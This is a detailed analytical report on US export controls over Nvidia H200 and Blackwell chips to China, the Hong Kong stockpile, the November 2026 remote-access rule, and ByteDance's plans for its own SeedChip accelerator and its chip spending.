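US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so Nvidia needs a US licence to send an H200 there. But Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, so a company can install the chip there without bringing it into the mainland, and its engineers can use it over a network.

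By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Chinese officials had let some chips through, and one person said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Three people said small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing still had not approved large-scale imports.

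Hong Kong could not easily put such a stockpile to work. TechRepublic gives the territory's installed data-centre capacity as about 581 megawatts and the power draw of an H200 as 700 watts. For all 600,000 chips:

600,000 × 700 watts = 420 megawatts

That is about 72% of Hong Kong's capacity, before counting other server components, networking or cooling. Existing customers already use much of this capacity, so a buyer with a licensed H200 in Hong Kong could have nowhere to run it.

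It is not clear who owned the chips. In August, the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips.

The real price was much higher. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly 2 million yuan in late 2025, judging by what Reuters' source said about later prices, or about 250,000 yuan (around $34,000) per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. Most of the Hong Kong chips were therefore probably not among Nvidia's sales for that quarter, and Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned them.

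Hundreds of thousands of H200s sat in storage across the border even though mainland buyers were willing to pay a large premium for them on the unofficial market. By the end of October, sellers there were offering that eight-chip server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation the previous week, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She did not say why shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's sales forecast did not include any sales of these products to China.

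The stockpile could explain why Nvidia stopped sending H200s towards China even though the US still allowed the sales. About 600,000 were already waiting for Chinese approval, so Nvidia had little commercial reason to send more.

Other explanations rest mainly on timing. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) linked the halt to the change of leadership and to new US export rules announced that week. It also reported that Nvidia had created a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg story, quoted Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". These details suggest that Nvidia's directors were paying closer attention to political risk,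 but neither Jones nor Kress gave that as the reason for the halt.

Kress's statement also does not settle what will happen to the chips in Hong Kong. If Chinese companies already own some of them, Beijing could admit those chips without Nvidia shipping more, so a later rise in the number of H200s in mainland data centres would not necessarily mean that Nvidia had resumed exports.

### The November rule on rented computing power

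The new US rules mostly concerned Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) became public on 16 November and took effect three days later. Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Officials will review applications case by case.

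Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for significant computing power as a combined TPP of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre could provide a Chinese company with up to 757 H200s and stay below the threshold. The calculation combines sites that work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips across linked buildings. The 10,000 chips that ByteDance reportedly received in the summer have a combined processing performance about 13 times the threshold.

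Under the rule, a data centre that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or it could face future export restrictions. Separately, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the US considered these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

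ByteDance had reportedly trained Doubao on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, so the restrictions affect a route it already used. It could benefit from one exception, because the requirement for data centres serving Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those social media companies use to choose what people see. TikTok's video recommendations appear to qualify, but training a chatbot such as Doubao does not.

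Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes a change to the January policy on H200 exports. Washington was still willing to consider licensed sales to China when Nvidia stopped selling H200s there. BIS (2026) said the new rule would bring controls on remote access closer to the existing controls on shipping chips. This makes the November rule easier to reconcile with the January policy, because a licensed H200 is an older chip subject to a tariff, a volume limit and customer checks, whereas Chinese companies could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad without going through that process.

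In early December, SemiAnalysis linked the rule to $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of its work. According to the same summary, SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. It also suggested that Chinese AI developers might train more of their models at home and run inference overseas. They would then need more powerful training chips in mainland China, just after Nvidia stopped sending licensed ones.

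### The argument in Washington

Trump said that allowing the sales would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff. Kessler argued in a January BIS press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". JD Supra's legal analysis *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes the aims of the January measures more practically, as giving US data centres priority for chips, encouraging manufacturing in the United States and making money from sales to China.

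The ecosystem argument concerns software as well as chips. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's hardware have a reason to keep buying it. If they cannot get Nvidia's chips, they have to adapt their programs to chips from Huawei or another Chinese company, which makes those chips more useful to the next customer. Huang had long made this kind of argument. In April, he said on a podcast that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

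Opponents wanted to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers and preserve the US lead. They could accept everything Huang said about software and still object, because an H200 helps its owner train models as soon as it is running, while any American advantage from keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software would come later. The objection is stronger if, as McGuire expected, Chinese companies use H200s mainly for training.

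The evidence from 2026 fits poorly with the argument for the sales, which is strongest if Chinese companies use Nvidia chips widely, including for everyday inference, which grows with the number of users. Beijing instead offered limited access for training and favoured Chinese chips for inference. Chinese developers would get American chips for the work that domestic chips did least well, while Huawei and its rivals kept a large protected market. The Trump administration had some warning of this. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a remark by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200.

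Supporters can reply that Nvidia's software matters most in training, so even limited sales preserve some dependence. They can also point out that known deliveries to the mainland amounted to tens of thousands of chips, far fewer than the US had licensed and not the flood of H200s that critics feared. But much of that restraint came from the Chinese government, which could change its mind.

There is also some doubt about how carefully the US weighed each sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals in recent months. Case-by-case review protects against risky sales only if officials have time to examine the customers and the evidence, though speed alone does not show that they approved an unsafe buyer.

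### Beijing's choice between computing power and self-reliance

The NDRC and China's industry ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions about the Hong Kong stockpile, so accounts of the government's reasoning rely on its decisions and unnamed sources. Reuters attributed the import limits to concern about depending on US technology. TechRepublic also described them as protection for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

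Chinese officials had good reason to worry about depending on imported chips. The US had cut off the H20 without warning in 2025, and Nvidia's halt in November 2026 showed that H200 supplies could also stop, even while US licences remained available. A company that had built its services around imported chips would then have to find replacements at short notice. Chinese chipmakers also need large customers to pay for development and find faults in their products, and each H200 used for inference could take some of that business away from them.

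Companies that need computing power now lose out. Reuters reported that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200, which made it useful for training, particularly with Nvidia's software. Waiting several years for better domestic chips could leave Chinese developers further behind, and high prices in the unofficial market suggest that many companies did not want to wait.

Officials compromise between these aims by allowing some H200s for training while steering inference to Chinese chips. Domestic hardware is easier to adopt first for inference because inference is more predictable than training. The policy gives Chinese chipmakers a large market and lets AI developers use Nvidia's chips where replacements are hardest to find. Keeping the remaining H200s in Hong Kong also lets officials admit more if a shortage becomes severe.

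The compromise assumes that the US will keep allowing exports of the chips China still needs, so it preserves the dependence Beijing wants to escape. An allowance of about 10,000 chips may also be too small for a company trying to match the largest American developers. And H200s stored in Hong Kong provide no computing power if there is too little electricity and space to run them.

SeedChip only partly fits Beijing's preference for domestic inference chips. ByteDance would own the design and depend less on Nvidia, but if Samsung manufactured the chip, ByteDance would still rely on a foreign foundry. The November rule made that reliance riskier by giving foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the strictest US controls when its designer or the designer's parent company is based in certain places. ByteDance could therefore avoid the H200's import problem and still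 need a manufacturer that US rules allow to serve it.

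## How ByteDance's chip would be designed, manufactured and supplied with memory

ByteDance needed a working design and a foundry that could legally make it, and both were hard to get. By November 2026, a ByteDance AI chip had reportedly reached tape-out and disappointed the company. Without a US licence, a chip designed by ByteDance alone would have had only a fraction of the H200's processing power.

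### A team from 2019 and a change of foundry

LatePost, a Chinese business news outlet, dates the start of the project earlier than Reuters does. It reported that ByteDance began building an AI chip team in 2019, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026). Shi Yunfeng, the team's head in 2026, had joined the company in 2018. He also led the team for data processing units, chips that handle a server's network and storage traffic, and reported to the head of ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine.

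Reuters reported that ByteDance had been hiring seriously since at least 2022. The two accounts can both be true if ByteDance had a small team for a few years before expanding it. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #ByteDance* describes an early recruitment round with only 31 openings, some for interns. ByteDance wanted chips suited to running its video, information and entertainment apps and did not plan to sell them to others. That description covers more than AI accelerators, so some early recruits may have worked on other kinds of chip.

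In June 2024, Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing a 5-nanometre chip with Broadcom. According to TechPowerUp, it was an AI processor designed to comply with US export rules, and TSMC would manufacture it. Production was not expected to begin that year.

By February 2026, ByteDance was in talks with Samsung. Mo and colleagues mentioned the Broadcom project as background but did not say whether SeedChip had grown out of it, whether Broadcom was still involved, or why the foundry had changed. Samsung's memory is one plausible reason for the change. US export rules are a less likely one, since they treat the two foundries in much the same way.

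### From architecture to working servers

A new data-centre chip commonly takes around two years to design. Engineers begin with the architecture, which sets how much arithmetic the chip can do, how much data it can hold and how quickly it can access its memory. LatePost reported that ByteDance modelled its accelerator on Google's TPUs and wanted better performance and energy efficiency for its own AI work. Engineers have to choose the architecture long before the chip runs a real model, so the chip may be a poor fit if ByteDance's models change in the meantime.

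Designers also depend on specialised software, much of it American, to lay out billions of transistors and check the result. In May 2025, the US told makers of this software that they needed licences to sell it in China, then dropped the requirement in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). If ByteDance really expected samples by March 2026, its engineers were probably still designing the chip while the requirement was in force.

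After tape-out, the foundry makes masks, the patterned plates it uses to print the circuits, and processes the first wafers. On an advanced process this usually takes three or four months. Engineers then check whether the samples start up, reach their intended speed, stay cool enough and exchange data reliably with the memory. Simulation catches many faults before tape-out, but it is far too slow to reproduce months of real use.

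If the engineers can correct a fault by changing only the upper layers of wiring, the foundry can apply the fix to wafers it has set aside half-finished, which saves many weeks. A fault in the transistors themselves usually means a new set of masks and another full production run.

Volume production brings the problem of yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A design can perform perfectly in samples and still be too expensive if most copies fail. Manufacturers can still use some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, if the designers included spares.

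Packaging then joins the processor to its HBM, which usually adds several weeks. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes this combination as the basic blueprint of all advanced AI chips, and cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. A packaging mistake is expensive because it can ruin a good processor and several good memory stacks.

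The package also needs a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the chips to the rest of the server. Substrates were scarce in 2026. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reported in September that ByteDance was competing for them with packaging companies and with the Chinese chip designers Huawei HiSilicon and Hygon. ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. That seems very high, at more than 60% of the total 2026 AI procurement budget that Reuters' source gave for ByteDance. But the shortage could delay a chip even after ByteDance had secured a foundry and memory.

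Finally, a compiler has to translate each AI model into instructions for the new chip. Nvidia has spent many years developing its own compiler. ByteDance's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to support the models it runs itself. Poor software can still leave most of a chip's arithmetic units idle, and engineers may need months to find out why after the hardware arrives.

### Could March samples become 100,000 chips by December?

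They could have, but only if almost nothing had gone wrong. The table starts from samples on 31 March, the end of the period that Reuters' sources gave. ByteDance has not published a schedule, so the durations are rough industry norms.

| Stage | Usual time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Test the samples and prepare the software | 2 to 4 months | End of May to end of July |
| Manufacture the main batch of wafers | 3 to 4 months | End of August to end of November |
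| Package the chips with memory and test them | 1 to 2 months | End of September to end of January 2027 |

The fastest schedule leaves three months to deliver the 100,000 chips, or about 33,000 a month, while on the slowest none would be delivered in 2026. A fault that required new masks would add at least four months, one to correct the design and three to make new samples, which would push even the fastest schedule into 2027.

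ByteDance could have saved time by ordering the main batch before it finished testing the samples. Companies in a hurry sometimes do this, but they may have to scrap the wafers if the samples turn out to have a serious fault.

ByteDance's plans for its own CPU offer a rough guide to SeedChip's timing. Chen reported that the company aimed to complete the CPU design by early 2027 at the latest and begin mass production in the second half of that year, which could mean a gap of about six months. With the same gap, a SeedChip design finished around the start of 2026 would enter mass production in about July, early enough to make 100,000 chips by December. But ByteDance was already using an early version of the CPU, so its engineers had probably found many of the faults that a first accelerator would still contain.

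ByteDance could probably get enough wafers, but memory would be harder to find. If SeedChip measured 800 square millimetres, close to the largest single chip a foundry can print, about 64 would fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If half of them failed, ByteDance would need about 3,100 wafers for 100,000 working chips, a modest order for a large foundry. With six HBM stacks each, as in the H200, those chips would need 600,000 stacks.

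### What a foundry may make for a Chinese designer

Samsung is a South Korean company, but US export controls cover its chips because it uses American equipment to make them. The US government used this power in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei. In 2023, it extended its controls to Chinese design companies that use American design software. Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service say the aim was to make it harder for those companies to send advanced designs to foreign foundries.

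Foundries could not always tell which designs the rules covered. A contract might bar a foundry from examining a customer's design files, and the customer could understate the chip's performance. The customer could also order fairly small chips and have another company combine several in one powerful package.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that any processor made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is an AI chip for data centres, subject to the strictest US controls. The same goes for any processor with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. The presumption applies to CPUs and phone processors as well as accelerators.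 A manufacturer can overcome it in three ways:

- A designer that the US has approved or authorised vouches for the chip's processing performance and performance density.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a US-approved list packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

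The transistor limit stays at 30 billion for chips with HBM, but for chips without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

ByteDance cannot vouch for its own design because the rule excludes companies headquartered in China, on the grounds that they could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. The rule also excludes their foreign subsidiaries, so moving ByteDance's chip team to Singapore would not make it eligible.

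The transistor count still had to be confirmed. Samsung and TSMC were both well placed to do this, because both are foundries and appear on the list of approved packaging companies. ByteDance could also hire an approved designer, and the original list includes Broadcom, Qualcomm and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Hiring a smaller Taiwanese design house became less attractive on 13 April 2026, because under the rule as written in 2025, a company not on the list could vouch for its chips after that date only if it had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days.

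It is not obvious how these provisions would apply to a chip that ByteDance and an approved company designed together. The rule added five definitions to the export regulations, but "designer" is not one of them.

If Samsung could not overcome the presumption, it would need a US licence to deliver the chip. The January 2026 policy that made H200 exports to China possible would not help, because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States and are shipped from there. ByteDance also could not avoid the controls by installing the chips in Malaysia, because the controls apply to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

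### How powerful a Samsung-made chip could be

A low transistor count only removes the presumption. The chip's actual performance must still be low enough for Samsung to send it to China without a licence. For a data-centre chip, the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text work out as follows:

| Total processing performance (TPP) | Performance density that avoids control |
|---|---|
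| Below 1,600 | Any |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Below 3.2 |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Below 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | None |

Since performance density is measured per square millimetre, a faster chip has to be spread over more silicon. A TPP of 1,600 with a density below 3.2 requires more than 500 square millimetres:

1,600 ÷ 3.2 = 500

The transistor limit makes that very difficult on a modern process. The H200's processor has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or roughly 98 million per square millimetre. A chip with the same transistor density would reach the 30 billion limit at about 306 square millimetres. At that size, a TPP of 1,600 would push its performance density above 3.2, so its TPP would have to stay below 1,600.

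That is about two-thirds of the H20's processing performance and a tenth of the H200's. If ByteDance made 100,000 chips at this limit, their combined processing performance would equal that of about 10,000 H200s, roughly the number it reportedly received from Nvidia in the summer.

ByteDance could get a little more performance from an older process, whose larger transistors take up more silicon. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres and a TPP of 2,000, and would pass both tests. But a chip made on an older process would use much more electricity for the same work, which defeats part of the purpose of a custom design. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would need fewer than 30 billion transistors spread over more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, which makes little commercial sense.

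If Broadcom or another approved designer vouched for the chip, the transistor limit would no longer apply. ByteDance could then use a large modern chip with a TPP just under 2,400, as Nvidia did with the H20. A chip with a much higher TPP would need a licence or an exemption, and Reuters did not mention either.

Such a chip could still be useful for inference, because the table sets no limit on memory bandwidth. A chip with a TPP just under 1,600 could perform about 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If it had the H20's memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s, it would take 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model considered earlier and 0.7 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. It could therefore serve about 25 requests at once before its processor became the limit, compared with 37 for the H20 and 206 for the H200. It would answer a single user about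 as fast as an H20, but it would be a poor chip for training.

Staying below the published limits would not make ByteDance's supply secure. The H20 also met those limits and was still restricted, and the November 2026 rule tightened the foundry controls.

These limits make SeedChip a less plausible substitute for the H200, but they matter less if ByteDance wanted a chip for everyday inference.

### Could Samsung supply the memory?

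The US first restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. Until then, Chinese chip designers could buy it in large quantities, and CSIS named Samsung as Huawei's most notable supplier. The restriction covers customers in China and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. It applies to Samsung and SK hynix because they use American equipment. US officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

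The controls require a licence for HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2, measured in gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of stack area. Each of the H200's six stacks supplies about 800 GB/s from a footprint of about 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of around 7. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), US officials said that every type of HBM then in production exceeded the threshold.

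CSIS gives the threshold as 3.3 instead of 2, and says that exports of HBM2, an older type, could continue. The difference probably comes from an exception in the same rules. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) explains that this exception lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries export some of the newly controlled HBM. It would not help SeedChip, because the buyer is not allowed to put the memory into AI chips.

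Samsung therefore could not send ByteDance standalone HBM, but it could supply HBM inside a finished accelerator. The HBM restriction does not cover a package that combines memory with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Officials assess such a package as a processor, under the performance limits above. If SeedChip was below those limits, Samsung could make the processor, attach its own HBM in South Korea and send ByteDance the complete chip.

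Nvidia had already shown that HBM could enter China inside a finished chip by selling the H20 there with 96 GB on board. TrendForce's *Latest US Rules Targeting Direct Export of HBM Will Hinder Development* (2024) predicted that Chinese designers of custom chips would have to rely on Chinese-made HBM, and that foreign memory makers might redirect supply to finished chips such as the H20. Having Samsung package the SeedChip would have let ByteDance bring in HBM the same way for its own design.

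This is a stronger reason than scarcity alone to think that memory was behind ByteDance's talks with Samsung. With most foundries, ByteDance would have to find a separate HBM supplier willing to send stacks to the packaging plant for a Chinese company's chip, which the US restriction makes legally risky. Samsung could keep possession of the memory until it was part of a finished product. But the arrangement would not have let ByteDance stockpile HBM or use it in another chip made in China.

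US controls on HBM don't apply to ordinary server memory, which was also scarce in 2026. If Reuters' source was referring to this kind of memory, those controls would not have applied to Samsung's deal with ByteDance.

### Qualcomm and MediaTek

ByteDance's work with Qualcomm, a US company best known for phone chips, mostly concerned other products, most clearly ByteDance's CPU. Chen reported in June 2026 that Qualcomm was helping ByteDance develop the CPU faster and secure foundry capacity. One source said ByteDance had been using an early version since late 2025, and another said the new version could tape out sooner than planned because demand was urgent.

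Correio do Brasil's *ByteDance Entra no Mercado de Chips com CPU Própria* (2026) attributed the CPU project to a shortage of processors and rising prices. AI agents have added to demand for CPUs because they spend much of their time running programs and coordinating tasks, which CPUs handle. A new CPU could even increase the number of accelerators ByteDance needs by letting it run more AI services.

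The foundry rule gives ByteDance a good reason to involve Qualcomm. A large server CPU can easily contain more than 30 billion transistors, and a foundry would have to presume that it was a controlled AI chip even if its TPP was low. In 2027, when ByteDance hoped to begin mass production, the limit for chips without HBM would rise to 35 billion, but a large CPU could exceed that too. As an approved designer, Qualcomm might be able to overcome the presumption by vouching for the chip's low TPP. Chen's sources did not give this as ByteDance's motive.

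A few days before Chen's article, Reuters reported that Qualcomm was in talks to provide ByteDance with custom chip design services. Constantin (2026), in *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*, called them AI chips and saw the talks as part of Qualcomm's effort to rely less on a shrinking smartphone market. RYT9's *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (2026), a Thai summary of the Reuters story, adds that the chips could include video processing units, which would suit the owner of TikTok, and that some would use technology from AlphaWave Semi, a specialist in high-speed connections that Qualcomm had bought the year before.

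The companies reportedly hoped to start commercial production by the end of 2026. Six months is too short to design and manufacture an advanced chip from scratch, so they must have expected to reuse a nearly finished design. But they had not reached an agreement, and ByteDance may have been considering other partners. No source has linked Qualcomm to SeedChip.

In October, TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was also in advanced talks with MediaTek. These chips would overlap with SeedChip more than the CPU would, because they could do some of the same work. MediaTek is also an approved designer, so chips it designed would not have to meet the transistor limit.

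| Project | Partner | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometre AI processor | Broadcom, with TSMC to manufacture | In development, June 2024 |
| SeedChip | Samsung | Manufacturing talks, February 2026 |
| CPU | Qualcomm | Design due by early 2027, mass production in the second half of that year |
| Custom chips, possibly for video | Qualcomm | Talks, June 2026 |
| Custom data-centre chips | MediaTek | Advanced talks, October 2026 |
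| TPU-like accelerator | Not named | Taped out in 2026, successor in development |

Some of these rows may describe the same chip at different times, but ByteDance was clearly relying on more than one design and more than one partner.

### The chip that fell short

The TPU-like accelerator in the last row is the only one with a known outcome. On 13 November 2026, TechNode relayed LatePost's report that the chip had taped out that year but had performed worse than expected. The team was developing a successor. Shi Yunfeng had submitted his resignation and was handing over his responsibilities.

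TechNode's summary does not name SeedChip, Samsung or any other foundry. The chip may well have been SeedChip, since it came from ByteDance's AI chip team in the year Reuters' sources expected samples. But ByteDance had more than one chip project, and the Broadcom design could also have reached tape-out in 2026.

If it was SeedChip, the dates only just fit. A design sent to the foundry in the first days of January could have produced samples by the end of March only if manufacturing took no more than three months. The samples may instead have been late. ByteDance could also have sent off the design in late 2025 if "tape-out" meant the whole trial production run, as the Chinese word for it, *liupian*, often does.

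LatePost's account, as relayed by TechNode, does not explain how the chip fell short. The chip may have run too slowly, used too much power or left much of its hardware idle because of poor software. US performance limits are a less likely cause, because ByteDance's engineers knew about them and would have set their expectations accordingly.

Chip teams normally begin the next design before the current one is in service, so the successor is not strong evidence that the first chip was useless. ByteDance could still use a disappointing chip for lighter work, such as running small models, but it would have much less reason to order 100,000 of them, because each would take up scarce memory and data-centre space. TechNode does not connect Shi's resignation with the chip's performance, though losing the head of the team is likely to slow the next design.

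A successor could not have much effect on Nvidia's sales for some time. If ByteDance sent the design to a foundry in mid-2027, it could expect samples that autumn and, on the schedule above, the first large batch between spring and late summer 2028, provided the chip worked.

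## How ByteDance divides its chip spending

ByteDance had to keep Doubao running and train new models throughout 2026, whatever happened to its own accelerator. For each job, it could use Nvidia chips in mainland China, rent Nvidia chips abroad, buy from Chinese chipmakers or wait for its own chip.

ByteDance can train a model almost anywhere, because a short delay between its engineers and the chips makes little difference. Nvidia's newest chips are especially useful for training, but ByteDance can legally use them only outside China. Moving Doubao's inference abroad would be harder. The chatbot's users are mainly in China, so using foreign servers would slow its replies and could mean exporting personal data, which Chinese law restricts. Chinese officials also want that inference to run on domestic chips. For customers in other countries, ByteDance can use chips abroad for both training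 and inference.

| Option | Cost | Legal limits | Performance | How ByteDance could lose supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200s in mainland China | About 250,000 yuan per chip in late 2025, including a share of the server; about three times that on the unofficial market a year later | US licence and Chinese import approval | Strong for both training and inference | Either government refuses, or Nvidia stops shipping, as it did in November |
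| Nvidia Blackwell chips abroad | Rent, for hardware that costs about $69,000 per chip | Since November 2026, a US licence for large amounts of computing power | The best of the four | Washington refuses a licence, or the host country tightens its own rules |
| Chinese suppliers' chips | Mostly unpublished | US limits on how the chips are manufactured | Behind Nvidia, especially for training | Chinese factories cannot make enough |
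| ByteDance's own chip | A large design cost, then a lower cost per chip | US foundry rules | Without a US licence, about 10% to 15% of an H200's processing performance | The foundry stops, or Washington tightens the rules |

### The Nvidia budget

ByteDance spent roughly 85 billion yuan on Nvidia's AI chips in 2025. It planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. Both figures come from people who spoke to the South China Morning Post. *AI Daily* summarised the newspaper's report on 31 December (de Sa-Mota, 2025).

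ByteDance planned an 18% increase for the year in which it hoped to make its first 100,000 SeedChips. SeedChip was also a much smaller expense. At a hypothetical manufacturing cost of 50,000 yuan per chip, 100,000 chips would cost 5 billion yuan, a twentieth of the Nvidia budget.

Reuters' source later said that more than half of a 160 billion yuan budget would go to Nvidia chips and SeedChip together. That is compatible with the earlier figure of 100 billion yuan, which is about 63% of the budget, but ByteDance may also have changed its Nvidia plan between December and February.

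ByteDance could not have spent the whole 100 billion yuan on H200s for the mainland. At the late-2025 price, the money would have bought about 400,000 chips:

100 billion yuan ÷ 250,000 yuan = 400,000

The US licences reportedly allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, which would have cost about 25 billion yuan. The roughly 10,000 chips ByteDance had reportedly received by August would have cost about 2.5 billion yuan. The rest of the budget had to go to other Nvidia products, data centres abroad or other suppliers, or stay unspent.

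China was also a less reliable place to use Nvidia chips than these budgets suggest. ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, three people with direct knowledge of its purchases told The Information. It stockpiled them because it needed computing power for more than a billion users and feared that Washington might suddenly cut off supply. But Chinese regulators then barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to two employees, leaving it with chips it could not use.

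The ban reportedly applied to new data centres, so ByteDance could presumably keep running the Nvidia chips in its existing ones. Officials let in H200s in the summer of 2026, and it is unclear how that fits with the ban. They may have relaxed it or made an exception, or ByteDance may have installed the chips at older sites.

The stockpile makes it harder to infer ByteDance's intentions from its orders. Part of the 85 billion yuan went to chips bought in case of a ban, so the figure overstates what the company's services needed that year. ByteDance could also order fewer Nvidia chips the next year by drawing on its stockpile, without switching to other chips.

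### Blackwell chips in Malaysia

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200 is part of Blackwell, the generation after the one that includes the H200. ByteDance wanted the computing power to do AI research and development outside China and meet demand from customers worldwide, according to Reuters, which relayed the report on 12 March.

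Aolani would own and operate the machines, and ByteDance would use them. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes the machines as 500 Nvidia NVL72 systems, server racks that each hold 72 of these chips. Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply the racks.

The plan was very large for Aolani. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion "if the plan goes through", according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. A spokesman said Aolani was operating with about $100 million of hardware at the time. It is unclear how many of the racks Aolani had installed by December. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also holding talks about more chips in Indonesia.

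Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000. That is far above the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case licensing to China, so the January rule did not help ByteDance bring these chips home. In Malaysia, the whole cluster would have had the processing performance of about 82,000 H200s:

36,000 chips × 36,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP ≈ 82,000

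This is about eight times what ByteDance reportedly received in H200s in the summer. It is about five to eight times the processing performance of 100,000 SeedChips, if ByteDance kept them below the limits above which chips need a US licence.

The price was also reasonable. The $2.5 billion hardware bill works out at about $69,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack. Per unit of processing performance, that is about 10% less than an H200 server cost in China in late 2025, and less than a third of what sellers on the unofficial market were asking a year later. ByteDance's rent would also have to cover electricity, the building and Aolani's profit.

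### Why renting was legal, and what changed

Ownership mattered because US rules already required a licence to export advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. If ByteDance had bought the racks for its own Malaysian subsidiary, the supplier would have needed a licence. But the rules had a gap for computing power that a foreign operator provided remotely, as 황 (2026) explains in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* for the South Korean news site iNews24. Nvidia said ByteDance could lawfully use such a cluster if its builders had complied with US export controls.

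Members of Congress had been trying to close the gap, and the House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, two months before the news about Aolani. In May, the Commerce Department restated that exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence, but that requirement did not affect a customer that only rented.

The November rule affected the Malaysian plan in two ways. Aolani is South-East Asian, so its suppliers now need a licence to send it B200s in Malaysia. They also need one if its data centre provides ByteDance with more than the threshold of 12 million TPP, which is very low for B200s:

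12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

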